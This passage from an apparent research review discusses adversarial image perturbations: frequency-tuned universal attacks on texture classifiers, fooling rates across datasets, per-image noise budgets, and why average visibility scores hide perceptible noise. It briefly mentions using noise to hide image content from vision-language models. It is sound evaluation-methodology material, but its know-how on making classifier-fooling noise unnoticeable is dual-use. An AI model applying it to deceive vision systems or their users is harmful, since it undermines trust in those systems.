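S rises smoothly from near 0 for coarse waves to near 1 for fine ones. The thresholds are for a mid-grey background viewed from 60 centimetres, at 33 pixels per degree. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, lists limits at twice the threshold, so halving them gives t. The next table uses λ_low = 0 and λ_high = 3, the setting for MINC, a large set of photographs of materials.

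| Wave | Cycles per degree | Threshold t | Factor λ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block average | 0 | 17.3 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Coarsest horizontal or vertical | 2.1 | 12.2 | 0.38 | 4.6 |
| Medium | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Finest diagonal | 20.4 | 34.4 | 3.0 | 103 |

The figures are wave strengths, not pixel changes. At its limit, the finest wave alone changes some pixels by about 25 grey levels and is three times as strong as the model's visibility threshold. The method therefore makes the noise less visible but does not guarantee that it is invisible. The limits do not account for masking and are the same for smooth leather as for gravel.

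The researchers tested the method on four networks for each of six texture datasets. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. The comparison attack also uses a generator but changes each pixel by at most 10 levels.

| Dataset | Ordinary generator attack | Frequency-tuned attack |
|---|---|---|
| MINC | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| GTOS | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| DTD | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| 4DLF | 87.8% | 89.5% |
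| FMD | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| KTH | 76.1% | 79.4% |

The averages are close except on DTD and KTH. On FMD, which has only 100 test images, the difference is three extra successes across all four networks. The more important claim is that the tuned noise is harder to see at similar fooling rates.

To support that claim, Deng and Karam show example pictures with scores from STSIM, an index of texture similarity. Their attack had the best score in every main example except one from GTOS, a set of photographs of outdoor ground, where another attack scored higher. They judged that attack's colour distortions more visible and concluded that the index did not capture them. They also replaced the visibility thresholds with one constant for all frequencies, chosen to give a similar fooling rate, and the noise looked worse. This is the right kind of comparison, but it needs to be repeated with viewers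 and a full set of pictures instead of selected examples.

The effectiveness of a universal pattern can depend heavily on the type of picture, even among textures. Patterns computed on MINC fooled classifiers on 94.0% of MINC pictures but only 18.9% of GTOS pictures. Each dataset had its own classifiers, so the pictures may not account for the whole difference.

On ordinary photographs, the earlier method fooled ResNet-50 91.7% of the time using only medium and fine waves, compared with 84.2% for a standard universal perturbation. Leaving out the coarse waves should make the noise less visible in plain skies at normal viewing distance, but the method still can't keep the remaining noise off them.

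*Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Huang, Guo et al., 2024) found that a small pattern repeated across the whole picture fooled classifiers much more often. Repetition may make the noise easier to see, because people readily notice regular patterns, particularly on a plain background.

### Setting the budget for each picture

An adaptive attack may still put much of its noise in locations that matter little to the classifier. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) keeps the average change per image fixed but moves more of it to important locations. On ImageNet, raising the share of the change in the most important tenth of locations from 10.5% to 21.2% increased the success rate from 24.0% to 40.8%. The largest pixel changes also grew, and the paper notes that the higher success rate does not imply better visual similarity. Important locations are not always textured, so noise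 moved to a smooth area such as a cheek may become easier to see.

*VIP* (2025) uses adversarial noise to hide parts of pictures from vision-language models. Its attack produced better image quality without a fixed perturbation budget than with an L_infinity budget of 0.2. The paper suggests this is because regions with different textures need different budgets, but it doesn't test that explanation separately. Another possible explanation is that the 0.2 budget was too generous, since it allows changes of up to 51 grey levels.

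Researchers can also vary the budget between attacks when they compare them. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) shows two sets of example pictures from four attacks. The first set uses a budget of 16/255 for every attack. The second uses the budget at which each attack succeeds about 50% of the time, which makes the comparison of visibility fairer. Each attack still uses one budget for all its pictures, so some pictures receive more noise than the attack needs to succeed.

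Minimum-perturbation attacks search for the required strength of each picture separately. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses the results to plot the share of pictures that keep their correct label as the budget rises. A single budget gives only one point on that curve, and a small change in budget can reverse a ranking. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the classifier by Mądry and colleagues ranked above a rival at an L_infinity budget of 0.3, but would have ranked below it at 0.35. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 recent conference papers on robustness gave results for only one budget.

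Bosman, Berger and colleagues study how the critical budget varies across images in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, using programs that check whether any perturbation of a given size can fool the network. For most adversarially trained networks, the critical budgets did not follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An average and a standard deviation may therefore describe them poorly.

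### What an average hides

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for its adversarial images at a budget of 8/255. For comparison, cropping two pixels and resizing the picture gives 0.074. Despite this low average, the paper reports that the noise is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of pictures, and it does not claim that the noise is invisible.

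An average of 0.067 could come from 100 pictures that all score about 0.067. It could also come from 90 pictures at 0.03 and 10 at 0.40:

(90 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.40) / 100 = 0.067

In the second set, viewers would probably see the noise plainly in one picture out of ten.

Averages from viewer tests have the same problem. Suppose researchers test two attacks on 80 textured images and 20 plain ones and record how often viewers notice the noise.

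| Attack | Textured pictures | Plain pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both attacks average 20%, but that average doesn't show which one suits a given image. Attack A is the better choice for an attacker who can pick a textured picture, and attack B is better for a photographer who wants to protect portraits taken against a plain backdrop.

Separate averages for success and visibility also don't show how often an attack fools the classifier and goes unnoticed on the same picture. If an attack fools the classifier on 80 pictures out of 100 and most viewers miss the noise in 80, the number of unnoticed successes could be anywhere from 60 to 80. It will be near 60 if the classifier is easy to fool on plain pictures, as Liang and colleagues' results suggest, because those are the pictures where viewers tend to notice the noise. It will be near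 80 if the attack mostly fails on the pictures where its noise is visible.

For each picture, researchers could measure the noise strength an attack needs and the visibility limit, which is the greatest strength viewers don't notice, then divide the first by the second. A ratio of 1 or less means an invisible attack is possible. Plotting these ratios against texture level, with and without the constraint, would show whether the constraint helps plain pictures or only those that already hid the noise well. Measuring a visibility limit takes many viewers, but a sample of pictures from each texture level would be enough to reveal a large difference.
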